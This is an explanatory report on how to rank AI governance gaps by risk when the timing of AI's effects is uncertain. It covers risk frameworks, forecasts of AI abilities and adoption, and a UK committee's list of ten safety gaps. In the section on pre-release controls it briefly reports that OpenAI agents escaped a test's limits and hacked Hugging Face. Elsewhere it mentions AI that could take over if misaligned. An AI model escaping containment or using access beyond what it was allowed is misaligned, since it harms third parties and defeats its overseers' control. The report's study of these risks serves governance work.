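# Prioritising AI governance gaps by risk when the timing of AI's effects is uncertain

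## What governance gaps are and why timing makes them hard to rank

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, public institutions and company practices that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. A governance gap exists where the rule, power, institution or enforcement needed to address a risk is missing or too weak. Suppose an AI system misreads scans in one hospital and no law requires the hospital to tell anyone. The gap is the missing duty to report, and because of it other hospitals will keep using the same system. Governments, regulators and company boards face many such gaps and must choose which to close first, because few of their staff understand AI and a legislature can pass only so many bills in a year.

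A panel of 40 scientists found in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) that dozens of governance instruments are already in use, but that they are fragmented and there is little measurement of whether they work. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review written with guidance from over 100 experts, lists prioritising among so many different risks as one of the main challenges for policymakers.

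Nobody can tell these leaders whether AI's largest effects will come in two years or in thirty. Part of the reason is that AI looks like a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use across most of the economy and that changes how other work is done. Electricity, the usual example, lit houses, then changed the layout of factories, then made possible household machines that nobody had planned for. The United Nations panel puts AI in the same class as electricity, the steam engine and the Internet. The effects of such a technology arrive at different times, so it helps to speak of an arrival date for each specified effect and to distinguish it from the date when a model first has the ability that makes the effect possible. For example, a model may draft a sound contract years before law firms hire fewer junior lawyers.

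A leader also has to choose a time horizon, the period over which to assess a risk or expect a measure to produce benefits. A duty to report AI incidents could produce benefits within two years. A programme to train a new generation of inspectors would look wasteful over that period but might be worthwhile over fifteen years.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), separated risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for doing so. A fire insurer with long records faces risk, while an investor in an untried invention faces uncertainty.

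Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, make a similar distinction for AI. Risk assessment depends on the likelihood of an event and the severity of its impact, and uncertainty begins where one or both cannot be reliably estimated. In cybersecurity, for example, policymakers may know that advanced AI can help with certain tasks without knowing how much more frequent or damaging attacks will become across an economy. They attribute the difficulty to limited historical evidence, fast-changing models, and tests that do not always predict how a system will behave once people use it. They treat timing as a third unknown, alongside likelihood and severity.

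Deep uncertainty goes further, because experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. The effect of AI on jobs comes close to this. Some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, as Bengio and colleagues report, while others argue that widespread automation could cut employment and wages significantly. Averaging the two forecasts would give a number that neither camp believes and would hide their disagreement about how an economy responds to automation.

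Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, turns this point from the regulation scholar Julia Black into a criticism. Fry argues that some AI technologies pose deep uncertainties whose probability and impact nobody can calculate, so a regulator who sorts them into risk classes is claiming knowledge that does not exist. The criticism matters because most AI regulation is now described as risk-based.

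### What "risk-based" means in regulation

Regulators often have less time and money than their task needs, so they sort companies, products or activities by the danger each one poses, spend most of their effort on the most dangerous, and leave the least dangerous largely alone. Fry recounts that this approach became popular in Britain during the 1990s, when policymakers believed that over-regulation was burdening industry. From early on, it was therefore meant both to direct scarce effort and to spare low-risk businesses.

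The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. It bans some uses, such as social scoring. It requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those employers use to manage staff, to pass an assessment before selling them. It imposes lighter transparency duties on limited-risk systems and none on the rest.

Black and her co-author Robert Baldwin identified five tasks in any such scheme. The regulator must say who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, categorise it, and link the categories to institutions and resources. Regulators perform all five tasks even when they do not admit to some of them. The first two are choices about values that more data cannot settle.

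Beyond this common core, the phrase has no single definition, and its meaning differs widely between two of Fry's cases. In European meat safety, the risk is to public health. Inspectors look for bacteria such as *Salmonella*, and an animal or carcass that shows signs of a problem is examined further. Countries measure risk in different ways even under identical European meat rules. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, relies on layers of responsibility in which business managers own their risks, specialist staff challenge them, and independent reviewers check the whole arrangement. It aims for a stable financial system and accepts that some failures will happen. Some scholars use "risk-based" for rules whose content follows from a risk assessment, others for tailoring a regulator's conduct, and others for managing threats to the regulator's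 own objectives.

Two bodies can therefore rank the same governance gaps by risk and reach different results without either making a mistake. A ranking means little unless its makers state whose risk they assessed and against which objective.

### The ISO 31000 cycle and the NIST framework

Two widely known guides set out the steps. *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), applies to any organisation and any kind of risk. It offers guidance, and organisations cannot be certified for following it. ISO confirmed the text in 2023 and has since marked it for revision.

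ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This is broader than the definition Régis and colleagues use because it includes good effects as well as bad ones and applies even when no one can estimate the odds.

The table follows the ISO process through the hospital example, with a health ministry as the body that decides.

| Step | Decision it serves | The missing duty to report |
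| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | What to look at, over what period, and how much risk is tolerable | The ministry chooses harm to patients over five years |
| Identification | What goes on the list | Staff notice that the same fault recurs in several hospitals |
| Analysis | How large the risk is, and how sure anyone can be | They estimate the number of patients, and how far voluntary reports already help |
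| Evaluation | Whether to act, study further, keep existing controls, do nothing or rethink the objective | They compare the estimate with the harm the ministry tolerates from other medical equipment |
| Treatment | Which measure to adopt, in what order, and who answers for it | The ministry weighs a legal duty against a condition in purchasing contracts |
| Monitoring | Whether the measure works and the remaining risk is acceptable | Staff count reports and repeat failures |

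In practice the steps loop. A surprise during monitoring can send the ministry back to its choice of objective.

The second guide is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is now updating it. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups the work into four functions. *Govern* covers policies, responsibilities and risk tolerance (the level of risk that a responsible body has decided to accept). *Map* establishes what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, and leads to a first decision on whether to build or use it. *Measure* assesses risks with tests and other methods, starting with the most significant, and informs choices such as whether to adjust or withdraw a system. NIST also tells users to document the risks they will not or cannot measure, which is useful under deep uncertainty. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*,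 a short guide to the framework, summarises *Manage* as setting priorities, responding and recovering.

NIST wrote for organisations that build, buy or run AI systems. A government ranking governance gaps is judging missing rules and institutions across a whole economy, so it must adapt the functions, for example by mapping sectors where a company would map a product. Bengio and colleagues also found limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice, partly because so few incidents are on record. The two guides are best used as an orderly list of decisions to make, and following them doesn't guarantee that the decisions will be good.

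### Where an unknown date disturbs the cycle

ISO lists "time-related factors" among the things to consider when setting criteria, identifying risks and analysing them, but leaves users to decide how to account for them. This is a minor matter for most organisations, but timing affects nearly every step of assessing AI risks.

The likelihood of a harm is meaningful only for a stated period. If a harm has a 10% chance of occurring in any one year, and that chance is constant and independent between years, the probability of at least one occurrence in *n* years is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This gives 19% over two years, 65% over ten and 96% over thirty. Two officials who agree on these figures may still describe the harm as "unlikely" and "almost certain" because one is considering two years and the other thirty. A constant yearly chance is also doubtful for AI, because its abilities and use both change from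 year to year.

Severity depends on how widely people use AI by the time the harm occurs, so any estimate of severity includes an implicit forecast of adoption. A fault in a diagnostic system matters far more if a whole health service relies on it than if only one clinic does. Concentration makes this worse. Bengio and colleagues note that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to everything that depends on it.

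Together these two effects can reorder a list. Consider three governance gaps, with invented numbers throughout:

- **The reporting gap.** No law requires organisations to report serious AI incidents. The result is one preventable failure every ten years on average, each causing 1 unit of harm.
- **The testing gap.** No public body can test the most capable models before release. The chance that a dangerous model slips through is 4% within two years and 40% within thirty, and the harm would be 10 units.
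- **The support gap.** No scheme exists to support workers through a sudden wave of job losses. The chance of such a wave is 2% within two years and 70% within thirty, and the harm would be 8 units.

Multiplying chance (or, for the reporting gap, the expected number of failures) by harm gives the expected harm over each horizon.

| Gap | Expected harm, two years | Expected harm, thirty years |
| --- | --- | --- |
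| Reporting | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| Testing | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| Support | 0.16 | 5.6 |

The support gap ranks last over two years but first over thirty, while the reporting gap drops from second to third. Both columns use the same information about AI. The calculations are crude and hold severity fixed, although it would change with real adoption, but they show that the choice of time horizon may determine which gap ranks first. A body could try to avoid this by weighting each possible arrival date by its probability, but under deep uncertainty experts disagree about those probabilities.

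Third, timing complicates treatment, because every measure has a lead time between the decision to adopt it and the point when it works in practice. If a public testing body needs four years to hire staff and gain access to models, founding it today does nothing about the harm in the two-year column, even though the testing gap ranks first there. The ranking shows where harm lies, but not where a decision taken now would reduce it.

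A slow remedy can also be out of date by the time it takes effect. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into force. For instance, some rules place duties on developers according to how much computing power they use to train a model. Developers have since found ways to improve a model's performance by using more computing power each time it answers, which a training threshold does not count.

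### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change its course easily but cannot foresee its effects. Once the effects are plain, the technology is so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as perhaps the clearest case of this Collingridge dilemma, since its social risks are hard to forecast until people use it at scale, and by then regulation is difficult.

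The "pacing problem" arises because laws can take years to enact and fall behind innovation. It calls for a different remedy from the Collingridge dilemma. A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem, but it would help much less with the Collingridge dilemma, because legislators would still not know what the law should say.

In the current debate on AI, this problem is usually described as the evidence dilemma. As Bengio and colleagues define it, policymakers who act early on weak evidence risk ineffective or even harmful measures that may become entrenched, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Collingridge was concerned with the loss of control over a technology as it spreads, but the evidence dilemma also includes the damage that a premature rule can do.

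Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to two causes. The first is that researchers cannot yet reliably explain why a model produces a given output, and tests before release do not reliably predict its effects afterwards. The second is that developers have information about training data, safety problems and internal tests that outsiders lack. Governments can do something about the second. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, transparency disclosures, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but these are too recent for anyone to know how useful they will be.

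The dilemma affects some gaps more than others. Researchers now have robust empirical evidence on harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in cybersecurity, but mainly modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical argument on risks that depend on future AI abilities. A ranking that gives extra credit for strong evidence will therefore favour harms that have already begun over those that have not, regardless of their relative size.

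## Estimating when AI's effects will arrive

A body that wants to rank its governance gaps should estimate three dates for each effect it worries about: when a model first has the ability behind the effect, when enough people use that ability, and when the effect on society appears. Most governance gaps depend on the third date, but most published forecasts concern the first. A forecast of when "advanced AI" will arrive can't supply the third date, because it leaves out everything that happens between a laboratory result and, say, a rise in unemployment.

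### Three dates for each effect

The time between these dates depends largely on how many people have to act. One criminal gang with a capable model could shut down a hospital's network within days of the model's release, so for cyberattacks the three dates almost coincide. The number of accountants would fall only after thousands of firms had bought software, learned to trust it, moved work over to it and left posts unfilled. That could take many years, even if the software could do the whole job on the day it was released. Other effects lie in between. A faulty AI tool for reading medical scans does harm once a few hospitals install it, but in most countries a medical regulator has to approve it first.

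How to estimate when an effect will arrive depends partly on the smallest number of independent decisions that could cause it. If one decision is enough, the estimate depends almost entirely on when AI gains the necessary ability, but if thousands are needed, most of the work should go into estimating the delays between that ability and the effect.

The lags are also uncertain, and combining them takes care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software able to do most of an accountant's work arrives in either 3 or 15 years, and that firms then need either 5 or 20 years to reorganise enough for employment to fall, with equal chances in each case. If the two lags are independent, employment falls after 8, 20, 23 or 35 years, each with a probability of 25%. The chance that it falls within ten years is therefore 25%, even though there is a 50% chance that the software will exist within three.

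Now suppose that an ability's timing and the lag that follows it are linked, because AI that improves quickly is also easier to adopt. An early ability is followed by the short lag 80% of the time, and a late ability by the long lag 80% of the time. The chance of feeling the effect within ten years rises to 40% (0.5 × 0.8), although the separate odds for the ability and the lag are unchanged. Much of the expert disagreement about when AI's effects will arrive is about this link.

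### How long earlier technologies took

The economist Paul David described the best-known case of slow adoption, the electrification of factories, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first generating stations in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half.

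David attributes the delay to the layout of factories. A typical plant ran all its machines from one steam engine, through shafts and belts. At first, owners often replaced the engine with a single electric motor, which saved little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, because factories could then be lighter and single-storey, with machines arranged in the order of the work. Few owners would rebuild while their old factories were still profitable. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

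Official statistics can make AI's effects on productivity appear to arrive even later than they do. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology spends heavily on training, new procedures and data. Statisticians count the cost of this work but mostly don't count the resulting know-how as output, so they understate productivity. Later the know-how raises output without any visible new investment, and they overstate productivity. The error forms a J when plotted over time. For computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that the true level of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official one.

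Productivity is a poor early signal of when AI's effects will arrive, because it could be flat either because AI is doing very little or because firms are still reorganising around it.

How far electricity can guide estimates for AI is debatable. Factories had to wait for power lines and motors, whereas any firm with an internet connection can use a new model on the day of its release. But reorganising work is still slow, and David attributes most of electricity's delay to that. Forty years seems a reasonable slow end of the range for effects that depend on reorganisation, but it doesn't help estimate when a harm that needs only one user will arrive.

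### Ability, adoption and productivity in late 2026

Ability is the easiest of the three to track. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long people take to do it, and finds the longest tasks that models can complete. Its original study found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Estimates of the more recent pace are nearer to four months, which would mean eightfold growth in a year. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

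According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because developers can train models intensively on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, but have more trouble when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. An effect that depends on checkable work should therefore get an earlier ability date than one that depends on judgement.

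Adoption is moving more slowly, but the share of firms using AI still more than doubled in two years. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, found that it rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* reports that a third of individuals in OECD countries used generative AI in 2025.

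A straight line through the two OECD figures suggests that half of all firms will use AI by 2030. An S-shaped (logistic) curve, which many technologies have followed as they spread, gives 2028. Two data points can't show which is right, so a reasonable entry would be "2028 to 2030, possibly later".

Even that date is weak evidence about jobs, since a firm may count as a user when only one team has a chatbot. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40% of working-age Americans used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The share of hours is surely higher now, but it is still a better measure to track than the share of users when forecasting employment.

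Evidence of AI's economic effects depends on what researchers measure. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems customer-support staff resolved per hour by about 15%. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI to official records, and found essentially no effect on pay or hours through 2024. The two results are compatible, because workers can save time on a task long before employers change staffing or wages. Both studies predate the models of 2026.

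Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers differ widely, even though programmers should be the easiest case because they adopted AI first. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, collected several of these estimates in August 2026. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. In an internal survey in April, staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated a speed-up of about 4 times.

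### Whether AI will shorten its own lags

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the leading case for expecting delays like those of earlier technologies. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies. They object to treating AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

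They describe a technology as moving from invention, to products built on it, to adoption and the reorganisation of work. Better models speed up the early steps. The later steps depend on how quickly people learn, organisations restructure and laws change, and higher test scores do little to speed these up. A run of impressive new models is therefore weak evidence against their view, which is mostly about the later steps.

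In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, published in July, Narayanan (2026) restated the position with an explicit condition. The framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

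The opposing case begins with that discontinuity. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over programming, then AI research itself, and reaches superintelligence within about a year. Once AI does the research, past rates of progress no longer predict future ones. The reasoning extends to adoption. A firm must rebuild its procedures around a tool, but it might hire an AI worker to do an existing job, and such workers could also do much of the reorganising. If this is right, the link in the accountancy example is strong.

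New evidence on the first half of this argument came in November 2026 from a METR team that spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team used internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The team saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

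The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public.

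The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo's group runs, revised its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. METR's report was the largest single reason for the change, so a reader who finds the 1.4 figure more credible than the 2 should revise their own forecasts by less.

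Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but treats whether progress would then keep accelerating as a separate question. For that to happen, more capable models must supply more research labour, the labour must yield more useful research, and the research must produce more capable models. He became much more confident in the first link but only slightly more confident in the second, because researchers need computing power for experiments and a shortage could still limit their work later.

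None of this evidence directly shows how fast hospitals, banks or ministries will change. A leader could accept METR's central estimate and still expect Narayanan and Kapoor to be right about employment for a decade. It would be harder for that leader to stay relaxed about cyberattacks, because their timing depends heavily on when AI gains the relevant abilities.

### How a forecast is made, and what it forecasts

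A forecast that looks precise may rest on a few guesses. The August update from the AI Futures Project set out a simple model for when an "automated coder" will arrive, defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the model, the speed-up that programmers get from AI, minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a speed-up of 20 required for an automated coder.

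The remainder must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the present speed-up is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound, the remainder starts at 0.04 and needs 8.9 doublings. That moves the date to spring 2030, so a disagreement about how much AI helps programmers today can shift the estimate by two years. The group also tried two other methods, one based on the length of coding tasks and one on company revenue, and all three gave similar dates. This agreement is mildly reassuring, although the same people chose the inputs for all three methods.

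Forecasts by different people often describe different events. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in early 2025 of AI like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel forecasts AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, forecasts the full automation of remote work. The philosopher Toby Ord collects these and other forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He adds his own forecast, for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if misaligned.

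Researchers' forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the largest survey of its kind. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For every occupation becoming fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same event, the 50% date was 2116.

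| Forecaster | Event | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, early 2025 | A "country of geniuses" in a data centre | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as a person does | Median 2032 |
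| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over and doubles the rate of progress | Median 2038 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| Researchers surveyed by Grace, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Researchers surveyed by Grace, 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 50% by 2116 |

Nearly all of these are ability dates. Ord's comes closest to dating an effect, since a doubled rate of scientific progress is a change in the world. The survey is three years old, and its 50% date for tasks was 13 years earlier than the one in the previous year's survey, so 2047 is not a reliable guide to the field's current opinion.

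### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed people should leave most of us with a broad distribution, one that spreads probability over a wide span of years. He thinks people are wrong to respond to such a table by picking a side and arguing for short or long timelines, as they tend to do. Someone with a narrow forecast gives almost no weight to the possibility that an equally capable colleague understands the matter better. These colleagues also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all of their evidence.

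His second reason is that the experts are less sure than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines. In the forecast Ord cites, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of reaching that point by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own distribution has a similar shape but is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five.

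Ord translates Kokotajlo's forecast into US presidential terms, which makes its breadth easier to see.

| When top-expert-level AI arrives | Kokotajlo's probability |
| --- | --- |
| Current term (to January 2029) | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Planning only for the next term, the most likely of the four, would mean planning for an outcome that Kokotajlo thought had a 65% chance of not happening. The table also explains some arguments between experts. One may stress that AI could transform the world within a few years while another stresses that it will more likely take ten or twenty, and both statements are true under Ord's distribution.

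Ord warns policymakers against two errors. The first is to pick a convenient date from the credible range. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also consider it credible that it won't. Respectable forecasts vary enough that a minister can find a late date to justify avoiding regulation or an early one to justify emergency powers.

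The second error is to wait until the uncertainty clears up. Ord thinks it very unlikely to do so before the events are upon us, and by then only the bluntest measures will be left. (His advice on how to divide effort between early and late arrival belongs to a later step.)

Every member of the AI Futures Project now gives at least a 35% chance that top-expert-level AI will arrive before 2028, which is more than Kokotajlo had given to the whole period up to January 2029. Someone following Ord's approach should therefore move some probability from later dates into the next two years. They should still leave some on later dates, because Narayanan, Erdil and many others have reasons for expecting delay, and the METR report addresses only some of them.

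Ord's interval is wide partly because "transformative AI" is vague, and more specific questions can have a narrower range of answers. The date when half of OECD firms will use AI is much less uncertain than the date when AI will double the pace of science. Forecasting specific effects separately therefore removes some of the uncertainty, though it won't resolve the disagreement about whether AI will speed up its own development.

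When that disagreement matters, as with the rival forecasts of employment, the estimate should show both accounts, because averaging them would hide the disagreement. Ord suggests mixing the distributions, which keeps both peaks. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* is hard to find, but a mixture doesn't require one.

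### How earlier forecasts scored

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record on earlier questions) predicted progress in AI and other fields. The institute reviewed the early results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both badly underestimated AI progress. On four AI questions, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but the superforecasters' median forecast was 2035 and the experts' was 2030.

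The forecaster Ajeya Cotra had a similar experience over a much shorter period. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best score when she made the forecast was about 5 hours. Within two months a new model reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged her forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

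Kokotajlo's group, by contrast, at first overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They had predicted a score of 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. But OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast. By August 2026 the group put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

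The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025, then earlier again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reproduces a November chart in which the group's members expect AI to beat top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028. Frequent revision is good forecasting practice, but it is also a reason for a ministry not to base a ten-year plan on the latest median.

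Predictions about use and effects have instead tended to be too early. The website AI Forecast Ledger (2026) records prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, one had come true, the prediction about the Olympiad gold medal. The failures included the claims that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a tiny and skewed sample, and some of the failed ones were close. Salvaggio notes that by May 2026 Anthropic reported that its model was writing 80% of the code the company merged.

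Forecasters have often predicted AI's abilities too late and their effects too early. This pattern fits the history of electricity. An estimator could reasonably correct for both errors by dating abilities earlier than the usual expert median and assuming a longer lag between abilities and effects than enthusiasts do.

Forecasting in general has a better record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. They looked ahead by hours to years, so the result does not directly support a thirty-year estimate.

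A ministry with little money can now also use AI forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. Nobody yet knows how well they handle conditional questions, such as how a new law would change the chance of an accident. Most governance questions are conditional, so for now AI forecasts are best used for near-term inputs such as adoption rates.

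### Writing down the range of dates

This step should produce a short written record for each effect, beginning with an event specific enough that two people would later agree on whether it had happened. "AI disrupts the labour market" is too vague. "Unemployment rises by three percentage points within a year, mainly because of AI" is more specific, although economists might still disagree about the cause.

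The record then gives the three dates. For the first two, a range works well, running from the year by which the chance reaches 10% to the year by which it reaches 90%. For the effect itself, the chance of arrival by a few fixed years is more useful, because some effects may never arrive. The table does this for the three gaps introduced earlier. All the numbers are invented, and those for the end of 2028 and for 2056 match the two-year and thirty-year figures used before.

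| Gap and effect | Ability exists | Enough people use it | Society feels the effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Reporting:** one AI fault causes repeated harm because nobody had to report it | Already | Already, in some organisations | Already. 0.2 failures expected by 2028, 1 by 2036, 3 by 2056 |
| **Testing:** a new model gives an attacker decisive help in shutting down a power supply | 2027 to 2034 | Within months, since one group is enough | 4% by 2028, 18% by 2036, 40% by 2056 |
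| **Support:** unemployment rises by three points within a year, mainly because of AI | 2027 to 2045 | 2031 to after 2056 | 2% by 2028, 22% by 2036, 70% by 2056 |

In the testing row, the ability is very likely to exist by 2034, but the chance of the attack by 2056 is only 40%, because somebody has to want to carry it out and defenders may stop them. Treating the date the ability arrives as the date of the harm would greatly overstate the risk.

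The record should also show how the main disagreement affects the estimate. The 22% in the support row combines two accounts of AI adoption. The chance of the job losses by 2036 is 10% under a slow account, similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's, and 50% under a fast one, similar to that in *AI 2027*. Weighting the slow account at 70% and the fast one at 30% gives 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22%. An official who thinks the two accounts equally likely would get 30%, and colleagues can then argue about the weights instead of the total.

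## Finding the gaps and checking that they are real

There are two ways to build a list of governance gaps. One is to list the powers and duties needed to control AI and see which ones nobody has. The other is to start with a list of risks and see which ones existing laws and policies neglect. The two methods give different lists. Both also turn up gaps that aren't real, because a general law or an existing regulator already deals with the problem.

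### Working from powers and duties

A good example of the first method is the UK Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which a cross-party group of MPs published in November. They found ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety:

1. No definition of acceptable harm, and no risk thresholds
2. No statutory power to get access to models
3. No independent check on companies' safety claims
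4. Too few controls on training, containment and use inside a company before release
5. No requirement to show evidence of safety before release
6. No mandatory incident reporting
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment
8. Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can undo
9. Inadequate liability and redress
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers

The second gap concerns the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that can test new models only because companies cooperate. The MPs point out that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that it will get access to models before release, or that anyone will act when it and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

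The fourth is about what happens before a company releases a model. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, recounts this in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter asking the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough. A law that applied only once a company released a model would not have covered the incident.

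The eighth gap applies mainly to open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. An order to halt deployment does not affect copies already on thousands of computers, so the remedy for the seventh gap does not work for these models.

Other gaps also depend on each other. An official with the power to halt a model needs access to the model to know when to act, and a threshold to justify acting. A government that treated the ten gaps as separate could close the seventh by creating this power, but be almost unable to use it.

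The committee calls all ten gaps "critical" and does not rank them, so a minister with room for one short bill could not tell from the list what to put in it. The numbering roughly follows the life of a model, from deciding what harm is acceptable to compensating people afterwards. The MPs do state a time horizon, saying that they deal mainly with domestic measures for the short and medium term.

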